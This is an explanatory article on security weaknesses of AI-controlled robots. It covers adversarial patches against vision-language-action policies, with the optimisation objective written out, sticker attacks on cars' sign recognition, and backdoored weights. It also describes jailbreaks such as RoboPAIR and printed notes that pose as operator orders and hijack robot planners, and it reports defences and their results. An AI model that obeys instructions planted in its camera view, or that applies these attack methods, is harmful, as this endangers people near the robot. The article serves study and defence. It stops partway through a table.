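# AI-specific security weaknesses in deployed robots: how they are documented and reduced

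## How an AI-controlled robot works and where it can be attacked

An AI-controlled robot is a machine whose movements come from a learned model. Engineers programmed each movement of older industrial robots in advance, such as going to a point or closing the gripper. The newer robots use a model that has learned from recorded examples to turn camera images and an instruction into movements, so one arm can handle objects and requests that nobody programmed individually. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (Adamopoulos, Fakhri and colleagues, 2026) lists companies bringing robot fleets into factories and warehouses, including BMW, Amazon and DHL, and tasks that such models can now do, including sorting, packing and assembly.

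Research on deliberate attacks against AI-controlled robots is young. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) collects 58 records of attacks up to mid-August 2026, 30 of them from 2026. Nearly all come from researchers' own experiments, and Liu and colleagues warn that the counts measure academic attention, not how often anyone attacks a working robot.

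### One instruction, from camera to motor

A hypothetical robot arm is bolted beside a packing table in a warehouse, and a worker tells it, "Put the blue box in the left-hand crate." The arm's parts and figures come from systems that researchers have described.

One camera looks down on the table and another sits on the arm's wrist. *StairVLA* (2026), a paper on robot control, used the same arrangement on a real six-joint arm, with images of 640 by 480 pixels. The arm also supplied eight numbers for the position, orientation and opening of its gripper. A microphone records the worker's voice, and speech-recognition software turns it into text.

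Pictures, numbers and text go to the policy, the learned model that turns what a robot senses and is told into actions. A vision-language-action model is a policy that takes images and a written or spoken instruction and outputs robot movements. Adamopoulos and colleagues describe the usual design, in which a first stage condenses the images and text into intermediate values and a second stage refines these in five to ten steps into a chunk of 10 to 50 future movements. The arm carries out the chunk, the cameras take new pictures, and the cycle starts again. One such model, π0, runs once every 500 milliseconds, and each run takes at most 100 milliseconds to compute.

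Between runs, the arm therefore moves based on old images. A single misleading image can steer it for half a second, and the error can grow. Liu and colleagues point out that a wrong movement changes what the wrist camera sees, which affects the next decision.

In some designs, the worker's request goes through a planning model before it reaches the policy. *ROSA* (2026) describes such a system for running many robot models in one factory. Its planner, which is slower than the policy, splits a long job into short instructions ("pick the screw pack, place it in the tray") and sends them to the policy one at a time.

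These models have one to five billion parameters, also called weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. They are smaller than the models behind chatbots, but the processors that run them quickly are too heavy, expensive and power-hungry for most robots. Many designers therefore use a policy server, a computer that runs the policy and sends actions to the robot over a network. In tests by Adamopoulos and colleagues, a server reached over Wi-Fi responded up to three times faster than a computer on the robot. *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (2026) describes another design, which keeps the large model in a remote data centre and leaves a small vision component and the final motor decisions on the robot. Both designs send camera images or movement decisions over a network that other people may be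 able to reach.

Middleware is the software that passes messages between a robot's sensors, programs and motors. Robots commonly use ROS 2, an open-source toolkit for robot software, on top of DDS, a messaging standard. One program publishes camera frames on a named channel, another reads them, and a third publishes movement commands. Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025), in *SoK*, a review of security research on humanoid robots, found that default settings in middleware often favour ease of use over security. If nothing checks a sender's identity, an outsider's program can pose as the camera or the policy. Genuine messages can also mislead if they are old. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that replayed sensor data may look valid when it lacks a trusted timestamp.

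The motor controller is the last stage and converts each command into joint movement. It runs much faster than the policy, typically at 1 to 10 milliseconds per cycle, so a security check that takes a whole second is too slow to prevent an accident, though it can help explain one afterwards. Limits on movement can act in time. On the *StairVLA* arm, the researchers capped each step at 5 centimetres and 0.20 radians (about 11 degrees), and each joint at 25 degrees per second. A safety filter is a component that changes or blocks a commanded movement that would break a safety limit.

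The last part is the emergency stop, a button that halts the motors. On industrial arms it usually has separate wiring, so it works even when the software has failed, but it depends on a person noticing the problem. It is also a target, because an attacker who can trigger it at will can shut down the packing line without causing any dangerous movement.

A slower path runs alongside this one. A cloud service collects the arm's logs, which the maker uses to train new versions of the policy. The maker sends these to the fleet along with ordinary software updates, so one altered update can reach every arm.

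### Where an attacker gets in

An adversarial input is an image, sound or text crafted to make a model err, and it arrives through the model's normal input channels. On the warehouse arm these are the cameras and the microphone, and an attacker may need only a printed label on a parcel. Liu and colleagues separate two cases that look alike. A printed pattern can distort what the model extracts from the image, while a legible sign can carry an instruction that the model reads correctly but wrongly obeys. Better image recognition helps against the pattern but not the sign, which calls for a rule about whose words may direct the arm.

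In a runtime compromise, an attacker controls the software that runs the model, feeds it data or carries its commands while the robot operates. This can happen on the policy server, in the middleware or on the arm's own computer. Even if the policy computes the right movement for the blue box, an attacker inside the middleware can send a different one to the motor controller.

Model tampering is a change to a model's weights or training data made by or for an attacker. It happens before the robot runs the model, in the training data, in the online repository from which the maker downloaded a ready-made model, or in the update service. Tampering can create a backdoor, which is behaviour trained into a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Although the trigger may be an object in front of the camera, the weakness is in the weights, and the robot can pass every routine test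 until that object appears.

Laws and standards often refer to data poisoning, in which an attacker adds or alters training examples so that the finished model misbehaves. They also refer to attacks on confidentiality, in which an attacker extracts information about the model or its training data, for instance by sending the model many queries and studying the answers.

Research effort is uneven along the path. Of the 58 attack records that Liu and colleagues collected, 29 involve cameras and other sensors, while 6 involve middleware, networks and outside services. Of 61 records on defences, 2 cover middleware, networks and outside services. Yet Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, judge that if attackers already have access to the computers, ordinary intrusion into the AI part of a system is often more practical than mathematically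 crafted inputs. A visitor with a printed label has no such access, so which route is easier depends on who is attacking.

### Flaws in code and weaknesses in parameters

A weakness is AI-specific when it lies in the learned parameters, so that correcting a line of code does not remove it. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, attributes the difference to the fact that data shapes a model, whereas programmers write the logic of other software. Fixing a model may therefore mean retraining it, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Why your current cybersecurity policies won't cover you for AI*, which summarises a CSET report.

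Two attacks on machine vision, both delivered through images, show how an ordinary software weakness differs from an AI-specific one. The first exploits a flaw recorded in 2018 as CVE-2018-5268 (a CVE number publicly identifies one disclosed software vulnerability). A crafted image file could make OpenCV 3.3.1, a widely used image-processing library, write data beyond the memory set aside for it. A programmer can correct the faulty code, and installing the corrected version removes the weakness. Surve and colleagues compare this flaw with an experiment in which printed patches hid people from an object detector. The detector's code worked as its programmers intended, and the error came from what the detector had learned, so there was no faulty line of code to correct.

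An attacker can easily combine the two kinds. Smith and Ingram report that in early 2024 investigators found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The files exploited Pickle, a Python storage format that can run code when a program opens a file. If the warehouse's policy server loaded one of them, the attacker would gain an ordinary foothold on the computer and could use it to alter the weights of the policy that drives the arm. Even if the operator later discovered the intrusion and closed the hole, the altered weights would stay in place until someone restored a clean copy. Smith and Ingram recommend checksums and digital signatures, which can detect changes made to a file after its publisher signed it, but not poisoning that happened before.

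An intruder who copies the weights can also study the model to craft misleading inputs. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes that knowledge of a system's internals allows stronger attacks. After patching the server, the operator therefore still needs to determine whether the weights have been altered and whether someone has a copy they could use to design misleading labels.

### Measuring an attack

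A tester can often demonstrate a flaw in code with a single run, but a weakness in a model's parameters is measured over many trials. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack trials in which the robot or model does what the attacker wanted. This rate depends on the stage at which researchers count success. Suppose an attack on the warehouse arm changes the planned movement in 80 of 100 trials, but the box lands in the wrong crate in only 20, because in the other 60 the movement was out of reach or a collision limit stopped it. The rate is 80 per cent at the planning stage and 20 per cent in the physical outcome. Liu and colleagues want researchers to report both, since counting a model's failure to refuse as a physical success systematically overstates the danger.

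Results from small samples are also uncertain. If a defended arm resists all 20 attacks in a test, the true success rate of attacks could still be as high as 14 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Attacks that aim only to make the arm fail also have to be compared with its ordinary error rate. If the arm drops one box in ten without interference, it has to fail more often than that under attack to show that the attack works.

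A defence is measured by how much it lowers the attack success rate, say from 60 to 10 per cent, and by how much it disrupts normal work. Both measures are needed because an arm that refuses every instruction has an attack success rate of zero but completes no tasks. Liu and colleagues therefore ask that studies also report normal task success, false stops and added delay.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after the chosen measures are in place. It depends on how many people will try an attack and whether a wrong movement would hit cardboard or a person's hand, as well as on the remaining attack success rate. It also includes attacks that nobody has tested. NIST observes that the machine-learning algorithms in wide use have no security proofs like those in modern cryptography, so engineers mostly adopt defences because they appear to work, and new techniques may defeat them.

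### The documents that record weaknesses and controls

A threat model sets out which attackers a system has to withstand. *Towards Robust and Secure Embodied AI* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2025) reduces it to the attacker's abilities and goals, and grades the abilities by access as white-box (full knowledge of the system), grey-box (partial access) or black-box (only able to send inputs). A threat model for the packing table might list a visitor with a label, a contractor on the Wi-Fi and a dishonest supplier of models. It can record assumptions and priorities, but it is not evidence that a defence works, and a defence tested only against the visitor may still fail against the contractor.

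A model card is a short description that a developer publishes with a model, covering its training data, intended uses and test results. It is a good place to report an attack success rate, if the developer chooses to measure one. The card cannot show that the weights on a given arm are the ones it describes. A bill of materials comes closer to that because it lists the components and versions inside a product. When a flaw in OpenCV becomes public, the warehouse can use the list to check within minutes whether its arm contains the affected version. Some makers also list models and datasets, though a listed component can still be unsafe.

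CVE entries suit ordinary flaws best. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August 2026, define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that can be exploited to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. It is disputed whether a policy's weakness to crafted inputs qualifies. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that it does not, because every model shares the weakness and giving each one a CVE number would not help anyone fix it. NVIDIA publishes models and so has an interest in the answer, but others take similar positions. OpenAI (2025) excludes "jailbreaks", prompts that get round a model's restrictions, from its own CVE policy, and minutes of the CVE Board record the view that most problems lie in the applications around models.

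Backdoors are the exception, because the CVE rules allow an entry for a product that someone has modified to make it malicious, and NVIDIA accepts that deliberately poisoned weights may deserve one. The CVE format suits other model weaknesses poorly. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) points out that a claim about a model has to meet a statistical threshold, and a CVE entry has no standard field for a success rate over many trials. A robot with no CVE entries may therefore still have a policy that a printed label misleads half the time.

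Many entries carry a CVSS score, which rates the technical severity of a vulnerability from 0 to 10. The base part of the score covers qualities that stay constant over time and across sites, according to the *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 User Guide* from FIRST, the association of security teams that maintains the scheme. A flaw in a robot arm therefore gets the same base score whether the arm is in a locked cage or beside a human packer. FIRST's newer *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) states that the base score measures severity, not risk, and users can add metrics for their own surroundings.

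A security advisory is a notice from the maker to customers that lists the affected versions, the fix and any temporary workaround. Because it is free text, it could describe a weakness in a policy as easily as a bug, and include advice such as keeping visitors away from the table. It contains only what the maker has found and decided to publish.

Makers must keep a file, called technical documentation, to show that a product meets legal requirements. It can include the threat model, the test results, the chosen controls and the reasons for accepting the remaining risk. European law names AI-specific attacks, including data poisoning, that makers of certain systems must address. The file is written for the authorities, who can ask to see it, so a warehouse that buys a robot arm will usually have to rely on the manual and security advisories.

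## Altered images that mislead robots and production cars

An adversarial patch is a small picture that causes a vision model to make mistakes when it appears in the camera's view. It could be a sticker on a packing table. To a person it looks like coloured noise or an odd scrap of machinery, and it contains no readable words, unlike the written signs that some robots mistake for commands.

### How an attacker finds a patch

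An attacker who has a copy of the model can run its training in reverse. The weights stay fixed, and a program changes the colours in a small square of pixels until the movements are as wrong as possible. At each step the program pastes the square into recorded camera images, runs the policy, and calculates which change to each pixel would increase the error. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, write the goal as

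$$\delta^{*}=\arg\max_{\delta:\,S(\delta)<\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p(x),\ T\sim\mathcal{T}}\big[\,J(P(x,\delta,T);\pi)\,\big]$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $\delta$ is the patch, a grid of pixel colours, and $\delta^{*}$ is the most damaging patch.
- $S(\delta)$ is the area of the patch, and $\rho$ is the limit on that area.
- $x$ is a camera image, drawn from $p(x)$, the range of scenes the robot may encounter.
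- $T$ is a random placement of the patch (its position, skew and rotation), drawn from the set $\mathcal{T}$.
- $P(x,\delta,T)$ is the camera image with the patch pasted in according to $T$.
- $\pi$ is the policy, and $J$ is a score for the damage to its output.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all those images and placements, and $\arg\max$ selects the patch with the highest average.

Averaging over scenes and angles allows a patch to keep working once printed. A patch tuned to a single image would stop working once the camera moved a little, whereas one that scores well over many scenes and angles also tends to work in new ones. An attacker can add changes in lighting to $\mathcal{T}$ in the same way. Larger patches can also be more effective. When Lu and colleagues enlarged theirs from 3 to 10 per cent of the image, one policy's failure rate rose from 20 to 79 per cent.

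The choice of $J$ determines the type of attack. In an untargeted attack, $J$ is the distance between the policy's movement and the correct one, and the attacker accepts any failure. In a targeted attack, $J$ increases as the policy's movement gets closer to one the attacker chose.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, built both kinds against OpenVLA, an openly published vision-language-action model. OpenVLA divides each component of a movement into 256 steps. Neighbouring steps differ by only about 0.007, so shifting the output by one step would hardly affect the arm's movement. Their strongest untargeted attack, UADA, therefore pushes each component towards whichever end of its range is farther from the correct value.

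Wang, Han and colleagues' targeted attack drove chosen components to zero, for example to stop the arm from travelling along one axis. The recorded paths did show less travel along that axis, but the team scored the attack mainly by how often the task failed, which does not prove that the arm made the movement the attacker wanted. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) aims to produce a specific movement, using natural-looking patches that steer the robot towards a chosen action for as long as the patch is visible. It also covers attackers who have no copy of the model and can only submit images and instructions and observe the resulting movements.

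### Patch attacks on robot policies

Most of the experiments use LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks in four groups of ten, one of which consists of long, multi-step tasks. The usual measure is the failure rate, the share of runs in which the robot does not complete its task.

The studies differ in what the attacker needs. UADA requires access to the whole model. The attack in *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) needs only the encoders, the parts that turn images and text into numerical features. Lu and colleagues made their patch on OpenVLA and tested it on other policies without using any information about those policies' weights or training. In *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026), Wang, Xu and Li made patches on one group of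 tasks and tested them on all four groups. One of their patches came from the method in *VLA-Hijack* (2026), which distorts how the model locates its own arm. Their targets included π0, which is also openly published, and OpenVLA-OFT, a faster and more accurate descendant of OpenVLA.

| Policy | What the attacker used | Failures without patch | Failures with patch | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | A whole OpenVLA model | 24% | 100% | Wang, Han and colleagues |
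| OpenVLA-OFT | Its encoders | 3% | 65% | Xu and colleagues |
| π0 | Its encoders | 15% | 46% | Xu and colleagues |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Only OpenVLA | 2% | 94% | Lu and colleagues |
| π0 | Only OpenVLA | 8% | 14% | Lu and colleagues |
| π0 | π0 and one group of tasks | 8% | 79% | Wang, Xu and Li |

Part of the damage an optimised patch does comes from having any strange object in view. A patch of random noise raised OpenVLA's failure rate from 25 to 47 per cent in tests by Xu and colleagues, but only from 24 to 28 per cent in tests by Wang, Han and colleagues. Optimised patches did far more harm than noise in both sets of tests.

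How well an attack transfers to a model the attacker cannot inspect depends on how closely that model is related to the one the attack was developed on. The patch from Lu and colleagues nearly disabled OpenVLA-OFT, which inherits most of its training from OpenVLA, but barely affected π0, which has a different design and training data. π0's failure rate rose by six points, which is not far above the noise, since π0 failed slightly less often with one older patch than with no patch.

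Lu and colleagues explain transfer with linear algebra. Suppose that the target's image features are roughly a linear transformation $A$ of the features in the attacker's model. If a patch shifts the features in the attacker's model by $\Delta z$, then the shift $\Delta g$ in the target satisfies

$$\|\Delta g\|\ \ge\ \sigma_{\min}(A)\,\|\Delta z\|-\varepsilon$$

where $\sigma_{\min}(A)$ is the smallest factor by which $A$ stretches any shift, and $\varepsilon$ limits the part of the change that $A$ fails to capture. In their measurements a single linear map explained about 65 per cent of the variation in the target's features. For a distant relative, $\varepsilon$ can be large enough that the formula guarantees nothing.

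The patches often look like pieces of a robot arm, with visible joints and grippers, although most of these attacks don't require that. Xu and colleagues suggest that the models rely too heavily on the arm's appearance, because robot datasets are small and the arm fills much of nearly every image. Wang, Xu and Li tested this idea by adding an ordinary-looking second robot arm to the simulated view. OpenVLA's failure rate rose from 32 to 96 per cent, and π0's from 8 to 55 per cent. The second arm needed no optimisation, so two arms at neighbouring tables in a warehouse might cause the same failures by accident.

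Results on real arms are fewer and weaker. Wang, Han and colleagues ran 100 trials on a UR10e industrial arm with a fixed webcam, covering grasping, placing and manipulating objects. The UADA patch succeeded in just over 43 per cent of the trials, compared with 100 per cent in simulation. The successful attacks made the arm move erratically. Lu and colleagues tried three tasks three times each on a real robot, and all the attacked runs failed. Wang, Xu and Li instructed a smaller arm to put a yellow duck in a blue bowl, and it failed once in 20 runs without a patch and 15 times in 20 with one.

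Lu and colleagues attribute the gap between simulation and reality to two factors. Real scenes contain more clutter, blur and distortion, and a real robot smooths its path, which reduces the effect of some wrong commands.

### Traffic-sign attacks on production cars

Researchers can rent production cars that read road signs with machine vision and test attacks on them, a check that robot arms do not yet allow. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that printed signs consistently fooled the system in one commercial car. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) later examined whether such results hold across products.

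The researchers tested four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, from top-selling brands in the United States, but did not disclose which car was which. They reproduced three published attacks that use stickers to hide a sign from the car, and generated each one using two public detection models. Two of the cars recognised STOP signs and three recognised 25 mph speed-limit signs, which gave 30 combinations of attack, model, car and sign, each tested in three drives.

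Two of the 30 combinations hid a STOP sign from the same car in all three runs, and the other 28 never worked. That car still recognised speed-limit signs under every attack. The overall success rate was 6.7 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent in the original papers against models the attacker could not inspect. One of the three attacks had fooled an unnamed commercial car in its original paper, but it failed on all four cars in these tests. Three runs per combination are too few to rule out an occasional success.

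Part of the explanation is that some cars remember signs they have detected. Wang, Xie and colleagues showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars behaved as if the sign were still there. To fool such a car, a sticker must hide the sign at every moment when the car could detect and store it. If an attack succeeds with probability $x$ in each of $m$ such moments, the chance of hiding the sign throughout is $x^{m}$, while the chance of making a fake sign register at least once is $1-(1-x)^{m}$. With $x$ at 50 per cent and five moments, the chance is about 3 per cent for hiding a sign and 97 per cent for faking one.

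The published success rates concealed this effect because they were averages over single images. One attack hid a STOP sign almost every time beyond 20 metres but only 10 per cent of the time between 5 and 10 metres, where the car would have detected it. Its average was 57 per cent on a model the attackers knew completely, and Wang, Xie and colleagues calculate that this falls to 7 per cent once the car's memory is included. Their formula treats the moments as independent, but a sticker that works in one image probably works in the next, so the true figure may be higher.

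Memory cannot fully explain the cars' resistance, since the car without it resisted every attack and the car fooled by the stickers had it. Carmakers also keep their models secret, and the results for π0 show how much protection a model can get from being unfamiliar to attackers.

The test conditions also favoured the cars. For safety, Wang, Xie and colleagues drove at 5 mph on the roof of a car park. At that speed, a car takes about 13 seconds to cover the last 30 metres to a sign. At 30 mph it takes just over two seconds, so a sticker would have to mislead the car for much less time.

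For these reasons, a laboratory rate is weak evidence about a product until someone tests the complete system. The packing arm may be more exposed than the cars, because OpenVLA chooses each movement from the current image and keeps no record of earlier detections. A maker that adapts a public model also gives attackers a similar model to practise on. A maker that trains its own model and keeps the weights secret is in a position closer to that of the car companies.

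### Defences for the camera input

Wang, Han and colleagues tested four older defences from image recognition and found that their patches got past most of them. Three newer defences, designed for robot policies, can be roughly compared because all were tested against UADA on OpenVLA in LIBERO. Xu and colleagues retrained the vision encoder on patched images. In *RECLAIM*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026) locate the patch and cover it while the robot works. Wang, Xu and Li compare the camera image with readings from the arm's joint sensors. Each group made its own patches and chose where to place them, so small differences between the rows mean little.

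| Defence | Failures under UADA, before and after | Failures with no attack, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on patched images (Xu and colleagues) | 97% → 78% | 25% → 27% |
| Finding and covering the patch (Zhu and colleagues) | 100% → 47% | 31% → 33% |
| Checking the image against joint sensors (Wang, Xu and Li) | 100% → 36% | 32% → 32% |

**Adversarial training** adds attacked images to the training data. Xu and colleagues' method generates new patches throughout training and adjusts the vision encoder so that a patched image produces nearly the same features as the clean one. It adds no delay when the robot runs. The gain was uneven, and under the UADA attack the retrained model still failed in 59 per cent of runs on one group of tasks and 97 per cent on the long tasks.

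An attacker who obtains the retrained weights can also re-optimise a patch against the new model. *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (2026) included a patch re-optimised in this way. Its method trains the encoder to keep the policy's attention on the objects in the task, and it had much lower failure rates under strong attacks than Xu and colleagues' method.

**Patch detection** leaves the model unchanged. The system from Zhu and colleagues looks for image areas that hold the policy's attention for a long time and that the arm's known position does not explain. It tries several ways of covering each area, such as painting it grey, blurring it or filling it from the surrounding pixels, and keeps the one that best frees the policy's attention and makes its choice of movement more certain. Under the same attack, the failure rate was 47 per cent with this system and 59 per cent with PAD, an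 older patch detector for general image recognition.

Without an attack, the defence reduces performance only slightly on average, but on the long tasks failures rose from 50 to 70 per cent. That figure comes from only 20 runs with each setting, but failures rose by a similar amount over 60 runs with harmless grey patches. The average time per decision doubled to about 550 milliseconds. Every twentieth step takes nearly six seconds while the system compares its options, so a packing arm would have to stop and wait. Zhu and colleagues did not test an attacker who designs a patch to escape the detector. On a second policy, NORA, the defence reduced failures under UADA only from 63 to 60 per cent.

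**Checking agreement between sensors** works because a patch cannot change the angles of the arm's joints. Wang, Xu and Li use those angles, the arm's shape and the camera's position to calculate where the arm should appear in the image. They then measure which parts of the image the vision encoder represents as robot. If the two are far apart, the system raises an alarm and masks the areas that contribute most to the mismatch. This check also recognised the added second arm, where five older detectors did little better than guessing or missed many cases. On the real arm with the duck and the bowl, it detected all 20 attacks and cut failures from 15 to 4.

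Wang, Xu and Li also built patches to evade the defence by adding the alarm score to the attacker's objective, which favoured patches that keep the mismatch small. When this term had a low weight, the patch still worked but set off the alarm. When the weight was high, the patch avoided the alarm but did little more damage than random noise. They tested this only with variants of UADA on one group of tasks.

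The check misses patches that change how the model perceives an object, such as the blue box, but not how it perceives the arm. It also relies on accurate joint readings and a correctly calibrated camera, so an intruder in the middleware who can falsify the readings could defeat it.

**Agreement between cameras** has less direct evidence behind it. The same sticker looks different from the warehouse arm's overhead camera and its wrist camera. Xu and colleagues found that two policies with both views, OpenVLA-OFT and π0, failed less often under attack (65 and 46 per cent) than OpenVLA with its single view (100 per cent). The three models also differ in training and design, so the second camera may not be the cause. The two-view policies also did not compare the views and raise an alarm when they disagreed. In one respect the test was harder for the policies than a real attack, because each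 camera had its own patch, whereas a real sticker would have to work from both angles at once.

**Agreement over time** uses earlier images to judge the current one. Zhu and colleagues keep a successful covering in place for up to 20 steps and reconsider earlier coverings as the scene changes. When they removed this memory and chose again at every step, the failure rate under attack rose from 47 to 96 per cent.

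How much the cars' memory helps depends on the attack. For one published method, Wang, Xie and colleagues calculated a success rate of 12 per cent for hiding a STOP sign from models the attacker could not inspect, but 64 per cent for making a fake one appear. An attacker who knows about the memory would therefore switch to fake signs. Requiring several matching detections before the car accepts a sign would make signs harder to fake, but also easier to hide.

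*CertVLA* (2026) offers a proof instead of a test against known attacks. It covers the image with a series of masks, at least one of which hides the whole patch, and compares the movements that the policy chooses under each. If the movements agree closely enough at every decision in a run, the proof guarantees that the robot acted consistently with what it would have done without the patch, however the patch was designed. The guarantee does not apply if the patch is larger than the assumed limit or if the movements disagree. The policy must also run many times for each decision, which Wang, Xu and Li say requires substantial computation.

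## Commands that misdirect language-controlled robots

Attackers can also use ordinary language to misdirect a robot when a language model chooses its actions, and some of these attacks require only printed text or speech.

### How a language model plans for a robot

In these robots, a language model plans the robot's actions. The maker writes a system prompt, a standing text that describes the robot and lists the functions the model may call. Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues found 24 such functions in the system prompt of the Unitree Go2, a commercial robot dog (*Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*, 2024). They include movements such as walking and lying down, as well as taking pictures.

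Suppose the warehouse arm has a planner with the functions `pick(object)`, `place(location)` and `stop()`. When the worker asks for the blue box to go in the left-hand crate, the planner receives the request with a camera image or a written map of the scene and returns the plan `pick(blue_box)` followed by `place(left_crate)`. A program runs the functions in order, and a policy or a conventional controller performs each movement. The planner receives the result so that it can revise the remaining steps.

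The list limits which actions the robot can attempt, but an allowed action can still cause harm. Robey and colleagues point out that a command to walk forward is harmless in an empty room but dangerous when someone is standing in the way.

The planner also has no reliable way to tell whose words it is processing. Many planners are vision-language models, which take text and images and answer in text. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, write such a model as

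$$y=f_l\big(f_v(I),\,f_t(p)\big)$$

where $p$ is the text prompt, $I$ is the camera image, and $f_t$ and $f_v$ convert both into the same kind of internal values. The language model $f_l$ combines them and produces the answer $y$. If the image contains a legible sign, its words reach $f_l$ alongside the owner's instruction, and nothing in the formula labels one as a command and the other as scenery. Training can teach a model to favour the owner's text, but that is a learned habit and can fail. *AuthGuard-R* lists further routes for outside instructions: transcribed speech, web pages, the robot's stored memory and messages from other AI agents.

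Two attacks exploit this design. In a jailbreak, the attacker instructs the robot directly, phrasing a harmful request to get around the model's restrictions. In a prompt injection, someone else is in charge of the robot, and the attacker places instructions in material the model processes. A jailbreak of the packing arm requires access to its microphone or control screen, but an injection may require only a note within view of its camera.

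### Jailbreaks from 2024 to 2026

Robey and colleagues built RoboPAIR, an automated jailbreak based on PAIR, an earlier attack on chatbots. One language model rewrites a harmful request and sends it to the robot's planner. A second model scores how fully the planner's response complies, and a third checks that the plan uses only functions the robot has. The first model uses the scores to revise the request, for up to ten rounds. PAIR lacks the function check, and its prompts often led the planner to write stories or call nonexistent functions.

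The team tested three systems on seven harmful tasks each, with five attempts per task. For Dolphins, a driving model from NVIDIA, the tasks included hitting pedestrians and ignoring a red light. For the two robots, the tasks included blocking an emergency exit, colliding with a person, spying on people and pushing warehouse shelves onto someone. Two human experts checked the results.

| System | What the attacker could access | Direct request | PAIR | RoboPAIR |
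|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Dolphins | The whole model, including weights | 5 of 35 | 9 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
| Clearpath Jackal, a wheeled robot with a GPT-4o planner | The planner, its system prompt and the system's design, but not the sensors or controllers | 1 of 35 | 5 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
| Unitree Go2, with GPT-3.5 | Voice commands only | 3 of 35 | 17 of 35 | 35 of 35 |

The perfect scores measure different outcomes. Dolphins only wrote driving plans, without moving a car, while an attempt on the Go2 counted only if the robot performed the action. The team had also extracted the Go2's system prompt and used it to prepare the requests on a computer beforehand, so the attacker knew more than the label "voice only" implies.

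Cruder methods did nearly as well. A fixed, hand-written wrapper around the request succeeded in 30 to 33 of 35 attempts on each system. The Go2's list of functions included one that switches off obstacle avoidance, and Robey and colleagues got the planner to call it. A maker can prevent this failure by removing the function from the list. Before publishing, they shared their findings with NVIDIA, Clearpath and Unitree.

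Two groups have since repeated RoboPAIR on other models, with lower success rates. In *RoboJailBench*, Yeke, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 Preview, a Google model made for robots. They gave it still images, each with a harmful and a harmless goal, and it had to answer "okay" or "deny". With RoboPAIR, the model accepted harmful goals in 17 to 81 per cent of cases across six image sets. Rewording the request to sound innocent while keeping its physical effect worked better, succeeding in 94 to 99 per cent of cases on four of the sets.

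Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, went further by running the plans in simulated homes. With GPT-4o as the planner, RoboPAIR led to the harmful outcome in 50 per cent of runs. The pattern was largely the same with DeepSeek-V3.2, a model from 2025. These results show that newer planners can still be jailbroken, but because neither group used a physical robot, it remains unclear how often a current commercial robot would carry out the resulting plan.

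How often a model refuses plain harmful requests is weak evidence of how well it resists attacks. In tests by Yeke and colleagues, the Gemini model refused 88 per cent of harmful goals when no jailbreak was used, and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 98 per cent, but the team ran the attacks only on the Gemini model.

### Signs and notes in the scene

Burbano and colleagues tested whether printed signs could redirect drones and cars. Their method, CHAI, uses a language model to suggest short phrases, keeps those that work across several images, and then searches for effective colours. The attacker can query the target model but has no access to its weights. Wording mattered more than appearance. In the drone-landing test with GPT-4o, signs with good colours but poor wording succeeded 6 per cent of the time, signs with good wording in plain colours 26 per cent, and signs made with the full method 73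 per cent.

The table shows how often the model gave the attacker's chosen answer. Some models gave that answer by mistake even without a sign. The first three rows use images the team kept out of the search.

| Task | GPT-4o, without and with sign | InternVL2.5 8B, without and with sign |
|---|---|---|
| Drone choosing a roof for an emergency landing | 0% → 71% | 22% → 52% |
| Drone looking for a particular police car | 0% → 91% | 15% → 67% |
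| Driving model choosing a manoeuvre | 2% → 82% | 33% → 51% |
| Small robot car, sign on the vehicle blocking its path | 4% → 88% | 17% → 54% |
| Small robot car, sign beside its path | 4% → 93% | 17% → 42% |

The robot-car figures come from photographs of real scenes under varied lighting, which makes them better evidence than figures from edited images, although they measure the model's decisions rather than collisions. The team also let the drone act on its decisions in a flight simulator. It always chose the safe roof when there was no sign, but landed on the unsafe roof in 92 per cent of runs with the sign.

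In the robot-car test, GPT-4o's explanation mentioned the obstacle and the risk of a crash, but gave the sign as the reason to drive on. Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in a larger test, reported in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*. They photographed a robot arm's table with paper notes on it and asked three models to plan a fruit-sorting task. Of 1,105 successful attacks, 99.9 per cent included an explanation that referred to the note. A harmless greeting on the same paper never led a model to choose the attacker's destination.

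Notes that looked like ordinary labels never worked, but notes that posed as an order from an operator or safety officer succeeded in 57 to 80 per cent of trials on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A more detailed command from the real operator sometimes made the notes more effective. When the command spelled out the full sorting rule, the overall success rate on Gemini rose from 21 to 41 per cent, partly because a note could now replace the rule.

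Samarakoon and colleagues also tested three simple defences against the same notes:

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
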